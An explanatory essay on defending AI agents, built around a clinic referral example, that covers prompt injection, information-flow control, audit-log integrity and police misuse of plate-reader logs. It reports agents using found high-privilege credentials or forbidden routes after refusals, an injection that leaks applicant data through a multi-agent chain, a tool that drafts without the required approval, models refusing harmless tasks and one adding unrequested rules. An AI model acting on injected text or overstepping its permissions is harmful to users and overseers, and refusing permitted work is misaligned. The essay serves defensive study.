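Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Prompt injection turns an agent into one. A stranger who plants a line in the hospital letter can't access the records system, but the assistant can. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which outside text causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

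The harm the planted line can do depends on what the assistant's login allows. If the assistant works under the doctor's own login, the line can make it do anything the doctor can, including opening thousands of records, sending email in the doctor's name, and perhaps issuing prescriptions. With the credential in the table, the line can affect only one record and one draft, even though the model may be just as likely to follow it.

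Injection still works often enough to justify planning for it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions across several model families, reports that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automated check.

Narrow credentials solve only part of the problem. The assistant has to read the hospital letter and draft the referral, so it needs both permissions. Its request to add a recipient comes from the same login whether the doctor or the letter prompted it. To tell the two apart, the software has to track where each piece of information came from.

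### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program copies, combines and summarises it. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether outsiders could have tampered with it. When a program combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind.

For example, the doctor, the nurse and the cardiologist may read patient 4182's record, while the doctor, the cardiologist and the hospital consultant may read the scanned letter. Only the doctor and the cardiologist may read a summary that draws on both. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the permitted readers of the two sources and *R* is the set of recipients, the software may send the summary only if

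*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂

The summary also counts as untrusted, because one of its sources is.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, combines such labels with a division of labour between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program for the whole task. For the referral, it might write this:

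```
letter   = read_scan(patient=4182)
findings = quarantined_model("List the heart findings", letter)
add_draft(to="cardiology clinic", text=findings)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the letter and passes it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the findings with labels for their source and permitted readers, and it checks the clinic's policy before adding the draft. The planted line reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the list of findings, but it cannot add a recipient or a fourth step, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter fetched the letter.

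Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed a more flexible system called FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Its planning model works step by step and can look at trusted results along the way. It would handle the same referral as follows.

1. The software labels the doctor's request as trusted.
2. When the scanned letter arrives, the software stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
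3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise the contents of that variable. The summary goes into another variable and inherits the letter's labels.
4. The planning model asks to add a draft addressed to the cardiologist, giving the name of the summary variable as the text.
5. A policy engine checks the labels before the call runs. The clinic might require a trusted origin for the choice of action and the recipient, and allow untrusted text in the body.

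Sometimes the next step depends on the letter's contents, such as whether the hospital wants an urgent appointment. The design lets the planning model send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receive the answer. An attacker might falsify that answer, but a single yes or no cannot carry a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. There were 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent built on the model GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The benchmark's scorer counted three successes against the version with policy checks, but the researchers examined and rejected them. The result depends partly on how they assigned the labels, because they marked as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark used.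 A clinic using FIDES would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

The protection was costly. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
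| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with the same checks. A business deciding whether to adopt it would also need to consider that the average across the four areas falls from about 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. Some failures occur because the policy is working as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity rule forbids. Other failures occurred because the model confused variable names, and using a stronger reasoning model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

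Neither design ensures that a summary is true. A planted line could make the quarantined model return an empty list of findings, and the software would deliver that list to the right cardiologist. An outsider who can watch which tools the agent uses might also infer something about data they cannot read.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work in teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and ran CaMeL on each. One agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put its summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed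 its own rules, and the researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if some tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy gives each agent two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separated channels. On a different benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the channels lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

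### Who writes the rules?

All these systems need someone to write policies or labels. A company can set one policy for everybody, but a rule that suits a hospital pharmacist may be wrong for a receptionist. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, published in July 2026, Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals for letting users set permissions for their own agents. They checked each for low user effort, formally precise rules, and deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same rule always produces the same decision. None fully combined all three.

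Twelve proposals reduced the user's effort, typically by accepting rules in ordinary language or having an AI model predict them. Of these, five also enforced rules deterministically and two made them formally precise, but none did both. In the clinic's case, a doctor can write "Only share what the specialist needs" in seconds, but someone or something then has to turn it into a list of fields and recipients. If a model does that, it may get the list wrong, and the software would then enforce the wrong rule every time. Michael and Roesner think a system could combine all three qualities. They also found that none of the proposals had formally verified its enforcement code, and that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

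They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users to approve every action that had a permission setting. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that its agent mode controls. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users switch an AI reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once. In Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, they could not withdraw a session's access to a folder.

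The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When email drafts were set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a person to decide, and the menu did not indicate that an AI reviewer might decide instead. These products change quickly, and outsiders cannot inspect their internal rules, so a clinic should test each setting itself before relying on it.

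### A written rule tested against a gate

Many software teams rely on a simpler control, a page of instructions that a coding agent reads when it starts work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word page of this kind and published the design and analysis plan before running the experiment. Four commercial or open-source coding agents worked on small programs with the page, a neutral text of similar length, or neither. Dhuri switched off the agents' usual permission prompts.

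Three of the agents also faced temptations. In some tasks, a service refused a request, but the documentation mentioned an old route marked "do not use". In others, a job's password had expired, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file beside instructions for a destructive command. Other tasks included planted text that contained either an instruction to post the agent's access token to a particular address or a recommendation for an invented software package. Dhuri added a specific rule about each temptation to the page. In all but the package tests, a simple filter with a fixed list and no AI model acted as a gate that could block forbidden requests.

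Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the page and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an open-source agent, running a DeepSeek model. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral text, though the service refused them in 3 of those 7.

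The experiment was meant to show whether written rules reduce such attempts, but it could not. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the page and agents with no text ran only behind the gate at these boundaries. Each combination of text and temptation also had only 15 runs, too few to draw a conclusion under Dhuri's own plan. One hint that the page mattered comes from OpenCode, which in all five runs without the page used the powerful password it had found. When OpenCode had the page, the password never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

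The page also had an unplanned effect. One line required any operation that might run twice, such as a payment, to check for a unique key, and another told agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the key requirement to parts of programs where the task had not mentioned it, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri, who wrote both the page and the tests, concedes that Codex's reading was defensible. One of the four agents acted quite differently on the same sentence, which supports the conclusion that written instructions work as advice.

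The gate gave consistent results because Dhuri knew the forbidden routes and could list them. But Dhuri had mistakenly left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them, and no layer would have stopped an agent from doing so. One run printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key.

### Does a well-trained model need fewer limits?

Some evidence suggests that most of these layers will just get in the way if models become reliable enough. In tests without CaMeL by Peters-Gill and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5, and 0% against GPT-5.5. In Dhuri's experiment, Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden requests in 60 steps behind the gate. For models like these, an extra check would have stopped few attacks and might have blocked useful work.

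But a test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as immunity, and point out that adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every leading model included. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the older attacks that the researchers selected, but 17.5% of newly constructed ones succeeded. A low success rate doesn't necessarily indicate good training either. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, perhaps because it could complete only 28% of ordinary tasks.

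The objection that layered permissions make a system less useful also weakens as models improve. The two strongest models lost less usefulness under CaMeL than the average model did, and FIDES was also more useful with a stronger model. Caution that comes from training reduces usefulness too, since Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the same benchmark.

A model's reliability is a good reason to relax some limits. If the assistant rarely makes mistakes, the clinic can let it rearrange its own drafts without approval, because a doctor can put them back. Reliability is a much weaker reason to give the assistant every patient's record. It doesn't need all of them for the referral, and the clinic can check what a credential gives access to far more easily than it can inspect a model's training. Training also can't supply a fact that the model has no access to, such as a consultant's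 departure.

Wei and Xiong go further and argue that authorisation, rather than the model's alignment with human aims, should govern agents. That seems right for deciding which records the assistant can open and where a letter can go. But an assistant with perfectly scoped permissions can still leave a drug allergy out of the referral, so the patient also depends on the model and on the doctor who reads its draft.

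## What must an audit log record, and how can tampering be detected?

Suppose the referral for patient 4182 reaches the cardiologist without mentioning the patient's drug allergy. The hospital may have left the allergy out of its scanned letter, the assistant may have dropped it from the draft, or the doctor may have deleted it by mistake. The investigator probably wasn't there and will have to rely on the clinic's audit log. They can tell from the log which of these happened only if it holds the right facts and nobody has changed or omitted any.

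### What one entry has to contain

The clinic might record these two entries, one when the assistant writes the draft and one when the sending program releases the letter.

| Field | Draft | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 November 2026, 10:42:07 | 16 November 2026, 10:58:33 |
| Person | Dr Osei, signed in | Dr Osei, signed in |
| Agent or program, with version | Referral assistant 3.2 | Sending program 1.4 |
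| Delegated authority | Read record 4182 and add one draft, until 11:05 | Send letters that a clinician has approved |
| Input | Record 4182; scanned hospital letter | Draft 2291, version 2 |
| Tool call | Add draft, version 1, to the cardiology clinic | Send version 2 to the cardiology clinic |
| Result | Draft 2291 created | Mail server accepted the message |
| Approval | None needed | Dr Osei, 10:58:31, for version 2 and this recipient |
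| Applicable rule | Letters policy 6: agents may write drafts | Letters policy 6: a clinician approves text and recipient |

If the allergy appears in the scanned letter but not in version 1, the assistant dropped it. If it appears in version 1 but not in version 2, someone removed it before the release, and the investigator should look for an entry recording that edit.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar set of fields for agents that work for hours or days. The log records the action the model proposed separately from the command the software ran, so an investigator can see where the two differ. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because that reasoning varies between models and versions, raises privacy concerns, and may be covered by a contract in which the AI company forbids customers to log it. When one agent delegates work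 to another, the second agent's entry refers to the first agent's request, so an investigator can trace the work back to a person.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the dedicated field returned only that match.

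A shorter list may become a technical standard. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has since adopted as a starting point. The July 2026 draft requires logs to record at least the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the action and the decision on it, the time and a tracking number, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum omits details such as the recipient. The clinic could therefore meet it with an entry showing that the assistant had permission to send a letter, but not where the letter went.

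Zhao also distinguishes an approval from a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. In a hypothetical example, a firm requires a person to approve each attachment and its recipient, and a separate server to record that approval, before the agent sends the email. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation under an employee's name, but the server's complete log has no matching approval. The email broke the firm's policy, even if the employee meant to send it. Neither a confirmation in the agent's log nor an approval on the server shows what the person understood.

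Much of this information is lost when agents share an account. Suppose the clinic adds a billing agent and lets both agents log in as "clinic-ai". The records system might then write the first line below instead of the second, which it would write if each agent had its own account.

```
14:20:11  clinic-ai                        opened record 4182
14:20:11  billing-agent 1.1, for R. Lund   opened record 4182 (invoice 880)
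```

The first line doesn't show which agent opened the record or who asked it to, so the clinic can't tell whether the look-up was legitimate. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Because the account is shared, an auditor can't tell which happened without another record.

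Entries about single actions are also not enough to explain a change in the assistant's behaviour over time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a health system whose AI assistant drafts visit notes. Some months after the assistant is introduced, a safety team notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The team needs to know which version was running at each visit, how its instructions had changed, how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved its wider use. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording these approvals, and any exceptions to the rules, in the same trail as the technical records. They write that such details are now often scattered across configuration files, vendor documents and email threads.

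### How a hash chain exposes a change

An unprotected log is an ordinary computer file. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) warns that people can easily rewrite such a file to describe events that never happened, and that intruders commonly alter logs to hide what they did.

Hash functions make such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, also called a hash. Cryptographers design these functions so that changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte fingerprints.

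In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ entryᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins the two items end to end. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of the record the assistant opened, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Record opened | Calculation | Fingerprint |
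|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4182 | 31 × 0 + 4182 = 4182 | 182 |
| 2 | 5317 | 31 × 182 + 5317 = 10959 | 959 |
| 3 | 2260 | 31 × 959 + 2260 = 31989 | 989 |

Suppose record 5317 belongs to an employee's neighbour, and the employee later changes the second entry to 5371. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 11013, so the fingerprint should be 013, but the log still has 959. If the employee replaces 959 with 013, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where 31 × 13 + 2260 = 2663 gives 663 instead of the recorded 989.

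The employee would have to replace every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards. Someone who controls the whole log can do that in moments, and the new chain will be perfectly consistent. Only a person who kept a copy of the old final fingerprint, 989, could tell. (The toy function is also easy to fool, since record 6317 would produce 959 as well. SHA-256 is built to rule out such coincidences in practice.)

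Checking one old entry against the end of a chain means recalculating everything after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software fingerprints every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

*R* = *H*( *H*(*h*ₐ ∥ *h*_b) ∥ *H*(*h*_c ∥ *h*_d) )

To prove that *c* belongs to the log, the clinic supplies *c* and two fingerprints, *h*_d and *H*(*h*ₐ ∥ *h*_b). An auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the one the clinic published earlier. Every doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries requires 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The auditor does not need to see any other patient's entry.

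### Protecting a log from whoever controls it

An intruder who takes over the clinic's server at 3 p.m. could rewrite the morning's entries and recalculate the chain. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, the property that an intruder cannot alter entries made before the break-in without being detected.

A server can protect its earlier log entries from tampering by using a secret key that keeps changing. The server uses the current key, *K*ᵢ, to calculate a stamp for entry *i*, then derives the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ), and erases the old one. A trusted person elsewhere keeps the starting key and can recalculate every stamp. An intruder who breaks into the server finds only the current key and cannot recover earlier keys from it, because the hash function *H* is practical to compute in only one direction. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer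 Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading earlier entries. Entries written after the break-in are not protected, because the intruder can stamp false ones with the current key.

This does not help much against the clinic's own administrators, who could have copied the keys before the server erased them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that outsiders still have to trust a log's operator if the operator also runs the system that protects the log. External anchoring reduces this dependence. The clinic regularly gives its latest fingerprint or root to someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service or a partner hospital. If the hospital received 989 on Monday, the clinic cannot present a chain on Friday that ends in 663 for the same entries.

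Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each protection adds by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recording how often their software detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Both, with external anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
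| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. No check inside the log detected different histories, since each version was internally consistent. The perfect scores mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. They also depend on the tamperer leaving the stored fingerprints alone, so an administrator who recalculated the fingerprints for the whole log would evade every check except the anchor.

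The protection adds little delay and needs little storage. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes for each, so a million entries would fill about half a gigabyte. For anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, with one root for every 100 events. At one event per second, an intruder could then rewrite at most about 100 seconds of unanchored entries. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, and the team compared the blockchain with other kinds of anchor by analysis, not by experiment. The team acknowledges that write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that parties who agree on a trusted intermediary in advance may do better with a timestamping service, so a clinic that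 already reports to a regulator probably doesn't need a blockchain.

### Proving that the clinic applied a secret rule

Some audits have to work without revealing what the log contains. For example, the clinic may want to keep its rule for urgent appointments secret so that patients cannot learn which answers raise their severity scores. A refused patient would still want to know that the clinic applied the same rule to everyone and did not invent a reason afterwards.

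Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The clinic could combine its rule with a long random number and publish the fingerprint of the result. Nobody can deduce the rule from the fingerprint. If the clinic later reveals the rule and the random number, anyone can check that they produce the published fingerprint, so the clinic cannot substitute a different rule.

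For each decision, the clinic makes three commitments: *A* to the rule, *B* to the patient's data and *C* to the decision. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the decision in *C*, without revealing the underlying information. Using the same *A* for every patient shows that the rule did not change. If a patient appeals, a court can order the clinic to reveal what the commitments contain.

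Such a proof can also cover properties of the rule. For example, Kroll and colleagues describe proving that a credit score would have been the same if the person's gender were different. If the rule is fixed, a proof like this would let the patient in group B find out whether the same request from group A would have succeeded.

The clinic can still seal nonsense in an envelope or refuse to open it. An observer would then know that the clinic had misbehaved, but not how, and a court might assume the worst. A valid proof also does not show that the rule is fair or that a nurse entered the right severity score. The proof also requires a rule that a program can apply. The clinic could prove that it approved every request scoring 70 or more. For scores between 40 and 69, the assistant may decide either way, so the clinic could prove only that a reason exists, not that it is a good one.

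*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to court-ordered surveillance, where disclosure could alert a suspect. Judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions, prove that these are consistent with one another, and jointly calculate public statistics without revealing individual cases.

### Events that never reach the log

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every event has an entry. Even a perfect hash chain establishes only integrity, because when the software fails to record an event, the next recorded event takes its place in the chain and leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

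Zhao proves that no cleverer check of the same log can solve this problem. Suppose the assistant sends letters *a* and *b*, both with a clinician's approval, and logs both. Now suppose it also sends letter *c* without approval, and its software leaves *c* out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their fingerprints, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, even though the clinic broke its promise only in the second. The assistant's log can therefore help to prove that the clinic broke its promise, but can never prove that the clinic kept it. To prove that, the clinic needs a record from a source that every outgoing letter must reach and that neither the assistant nor the team running it controls.

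In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested tamper detection on coding agents. The software that runs an agent, called its harness, usually writes the agent's log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its log as it worked. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed inspection in all 28 runs, but a second log, kept outside the harness, exposed every falsehood.

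Such omissions also happen without falsification. The unmodified research agent SWE-agent accepted only one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, the harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs omitted tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked orderly and complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

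Mechanically comparing a log with a second, outside log detects tampering far better than reading it carefully. When the researchers altered logs in one place each, the AI reader that best distinguished altered from untouched copies flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. In a test whose rules the team had fixed beforehand, the mechanical comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented text in 84 unaltered logs.

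The outside log needs to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness falsely reported to the model, and in its own log, that a failed software test had passed. The outside record of messages contained the same false result, but a separate record of what the computer had run showed the failure in all 11 cases. These were short coding tasks with only a few agents, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the outside log is honest. The model provider's stored copies can serve as a further check, since they matched the outside log in all 708 calls that the researchers compared.

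The clinic already has two suitable sources, its records system and its mail server. Each can keep its own log, preferably managed by different staff from those who run the assistant. Every night a program can compare the assistant's log with the mail server's and flag any letter that appears in only one. Tight permissions make this check more effective. The clinic's sandbox lets the assistant connect only to the records system and the letter queue, so these logs cover every route it is meant to have.

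### Gaps in Microsoft's logs

Many organisations rely on a software supplier to keep their logs, and the supplier can miss events too. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read and summarise a company's files. According to Microsoft's documentation, its audit records can include the user, the agent and its version, the AI model, the files Copilot opened and any policy that blocked it.

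On 4 July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio, named in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* as Zack Korman, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, this could happen by accident, or a user could cause it on purpose. Korman reported the problem at once, but another security specialist, Michael Bargury, had already disclosed it about a year earlier.

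Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws, and on 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Microsoft explained that it issues these numbers when customers need to act, whereas this fix would install itself. It added that the flaw was not "critical". Korman accepts that this matched Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

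Pistachio sells security products, and its account is the main public source for the exchange. Even so, Microsoft's reasoning has a clear weakness, because the update could correct future logs but not restore missing entries. A hospital that had used Copilot to read patient files needed to know that its earlier log might be incomplete, particularly if it relied on that log to comply with health privacy law or to clear an employee of snooping. Without a notice, it would have had no reason to look for other evidence.

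Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as recorded. They concerned how people signed in to an agent, who could use it, whether it logged conversations, and when a new version went live. Someone could therefore have turned off an agent's conversation log without the audit log recording it.

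Microsoft fixed all four by early October, after Datadog reported them. In November, Datadog found that two were again missing from the log. Microsoft worked on another fix, but on 2 March 2026 it told Datadog that it could not reproduce the fault. Datadog published its findings eight days later, when the two events were still not appearing consistently. Datadog sells monitoring software, but its detailed timeline makes its account easier to assess.

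Korman and Datadog found these gaps by performing an action and checking whether the expected entry appeared. The clinic can run the same test on a fictional patient's record every week and after each software update, because a gap can return after a fix.

### The privacy cost of logging everything

A log that stores every input and result becomes a second copy of the patients' records, often managed by different people. Even a list of look-ups can reveal sensitive information, such as that a psychiatrist opened a certain person's file. Keeping a second log for completeness adds to the exposure. Zhao therefore recommends that the outside record hold only the fields needed to check the promise.

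The clinic can begin by keeping sensitive text out of the main log. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only fingerprints and basic details in the chain, and store the full content separately in encrypted form. But a fingerprint can still reveal what it covers. If the clinic uses four-digit record numbers, anyone can fingerprint all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. The clinic can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record number before calculating the fingerprint, as in a commitment.

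Role-based access, which ties permissions to a person's job, limits who can read the rest. A security engineer might see times, tools and decisions, while only the privacy officer can open the text of a letter, and the system logs each opening. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under a separate key, so the clinic could give an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But the keys for a batch all derive from one master key, so a court that obtained it could read the whole batch.

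Deleting an old entry when its retention period ends would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, avoids this by calculating its chain from fingerprints and decisions, so the chain still passes inspection after the software erases the encrypted content. The software keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new one recording the erasure. To erase an event in the Agent Flight Recorder design, the clinic has to destroy the event's key and also destroy or replace the batch key, because the software can derive the event's key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy European data protection law.

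Erasure also limits what investigators can find. Microsoft keeps its logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but the delays in Ojewale and colleagues' example took several months to attract attention. If the clinic erased the content of its letters after 30 days and the cardiologist noticed the missing allergy on day 40, investigators could still use the log to prove that Dr Osei had approved version 2 at 10:58, but not to check whether that version had mentioned the allergy.

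## Do audit logs prevent misuse?

The entry showing that Dr Osei approved version 2 at 10:58 does not protect patients by itself. Someone has to read it, ask Dr Osei what happened to the allergy, and be able to act on the answer. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, built an influential account of accountability around these steps in 2007. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) summarises it as a procedure in which an actor answers to a forum that can question the actor, judge the answer and require a correction or some other consequence. The forum, which might be a manager, a court, a regulator or an elected council, can use a log as evidence but still has to carry out the procedure itself.

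Shi and DiFranzo looked for the parts of this procedure in 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and some products may have appeal routes that nobody has described in public.

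American police forces provide a much larger test of what happens to a log once it exists.

### What outsiders found in Flock's logs

Flock Safety sells AI-assisted roadside cameras that read licence plates and recognise features such as roof racks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month for about 7,000 law enforcement agencies. An officer enters a plate or a description of a car, and the system returns where and when cameras recorded it. The software logs each search with the officer's name and a stated reason. Most departments share their cameras widely, so a single search can cover thousands of departments, each of which receives an entry in what Flock calls its network audit.

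The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies had logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that police had used the system to track protesters and run discriminatory searches targeting Romani people.

In another analysis, EFF found police using the cameras to check whether children lived in the right school district. Police at Buford City Schools in Georgia, which has about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 such searches between January 2025 and March 2026, over half of all their searches. Some covered more than 5,800 camera networks across the country. The officers openly entered "residency verification" or "RV" as the reason. When journalists asked, a spokesperson defended the practice as a way to address residency fraud. The log worked as intended and people read it, but the officials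 in charge saw nothing wrong with the searches.

Delhi Township in Ohio, which ran 35 such searches, also defended them. It told EFF that officers were investigating forms they already suspected were false, and that it would change how officers document these searches.

Many entries are much less informative. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over these cameras, obtained two years of search records from Norfolk, Virginia. The three most common reasons given, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason without anyone noticing.

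### Who found the stalking cases?

The firm also keeps a public list of incidents involving automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). By September 2026 it contained 197, drawn from news reports and public records. Some are camera errors rather than misuse, and a few involve other companies' cameras. The firm classes more than 50 as stalking, meaning that an officer tracked a partner, a romantic rival or a relative. Many of these cases are still open. Most entries don't explain how the case came to light, but these are some that do.

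| Place | Conduct | Who found it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niceville, Florida | Tracking another officer and that officer's spouse | Internal audit | No-contest plea to several charges |
| Greer, South Carolina | Alleged tracking of a subordinate | Internal audit | Dismissal |
| Habersham County, Georgia | Alleged tracking of partners by two deputies | Internal audits | Dismissals and criminal charges |
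| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands of searches for a former fiancée's plate, according to the sheriff's office | A reporter | Dismissal |
| Sarasota, Florida | Hundreds of alleged searches for one plate | A reporter | Dismissal and arrest |
| Menasha, Wisconsin | Alleged tracking of a former girlfriend | The former girlfriend | Criminal charge |
| Winnebago County, Illinois | Alleged tracking of a former girlfriend and her new partner | The couple, when they sought a protection order | Criminal charges |
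| Stow, Massachusetts | Alleged stalking of a former partner | The former partner, through a public website | Unpaid leave and a criminal complaint |

In Jefferson Parish, the searches had accumulated over several years before the reporter asked about them. A weekly count of searches per plate would have exposed them without anyone having to judge individual entries. In Milwaukee, a detective's alleged misuse came to light only after the department had assigned that detective to investigate a colleague's searches.

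Sometimes the person responsible for reviewing the log is the one who most needs oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that in some towns the police chief administers the Flock account, and that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over their own searches. In such a department, the log may be complete, but nobody can use it to hold the chief accountable unless a mayor, a council or an outside police force reviews it.

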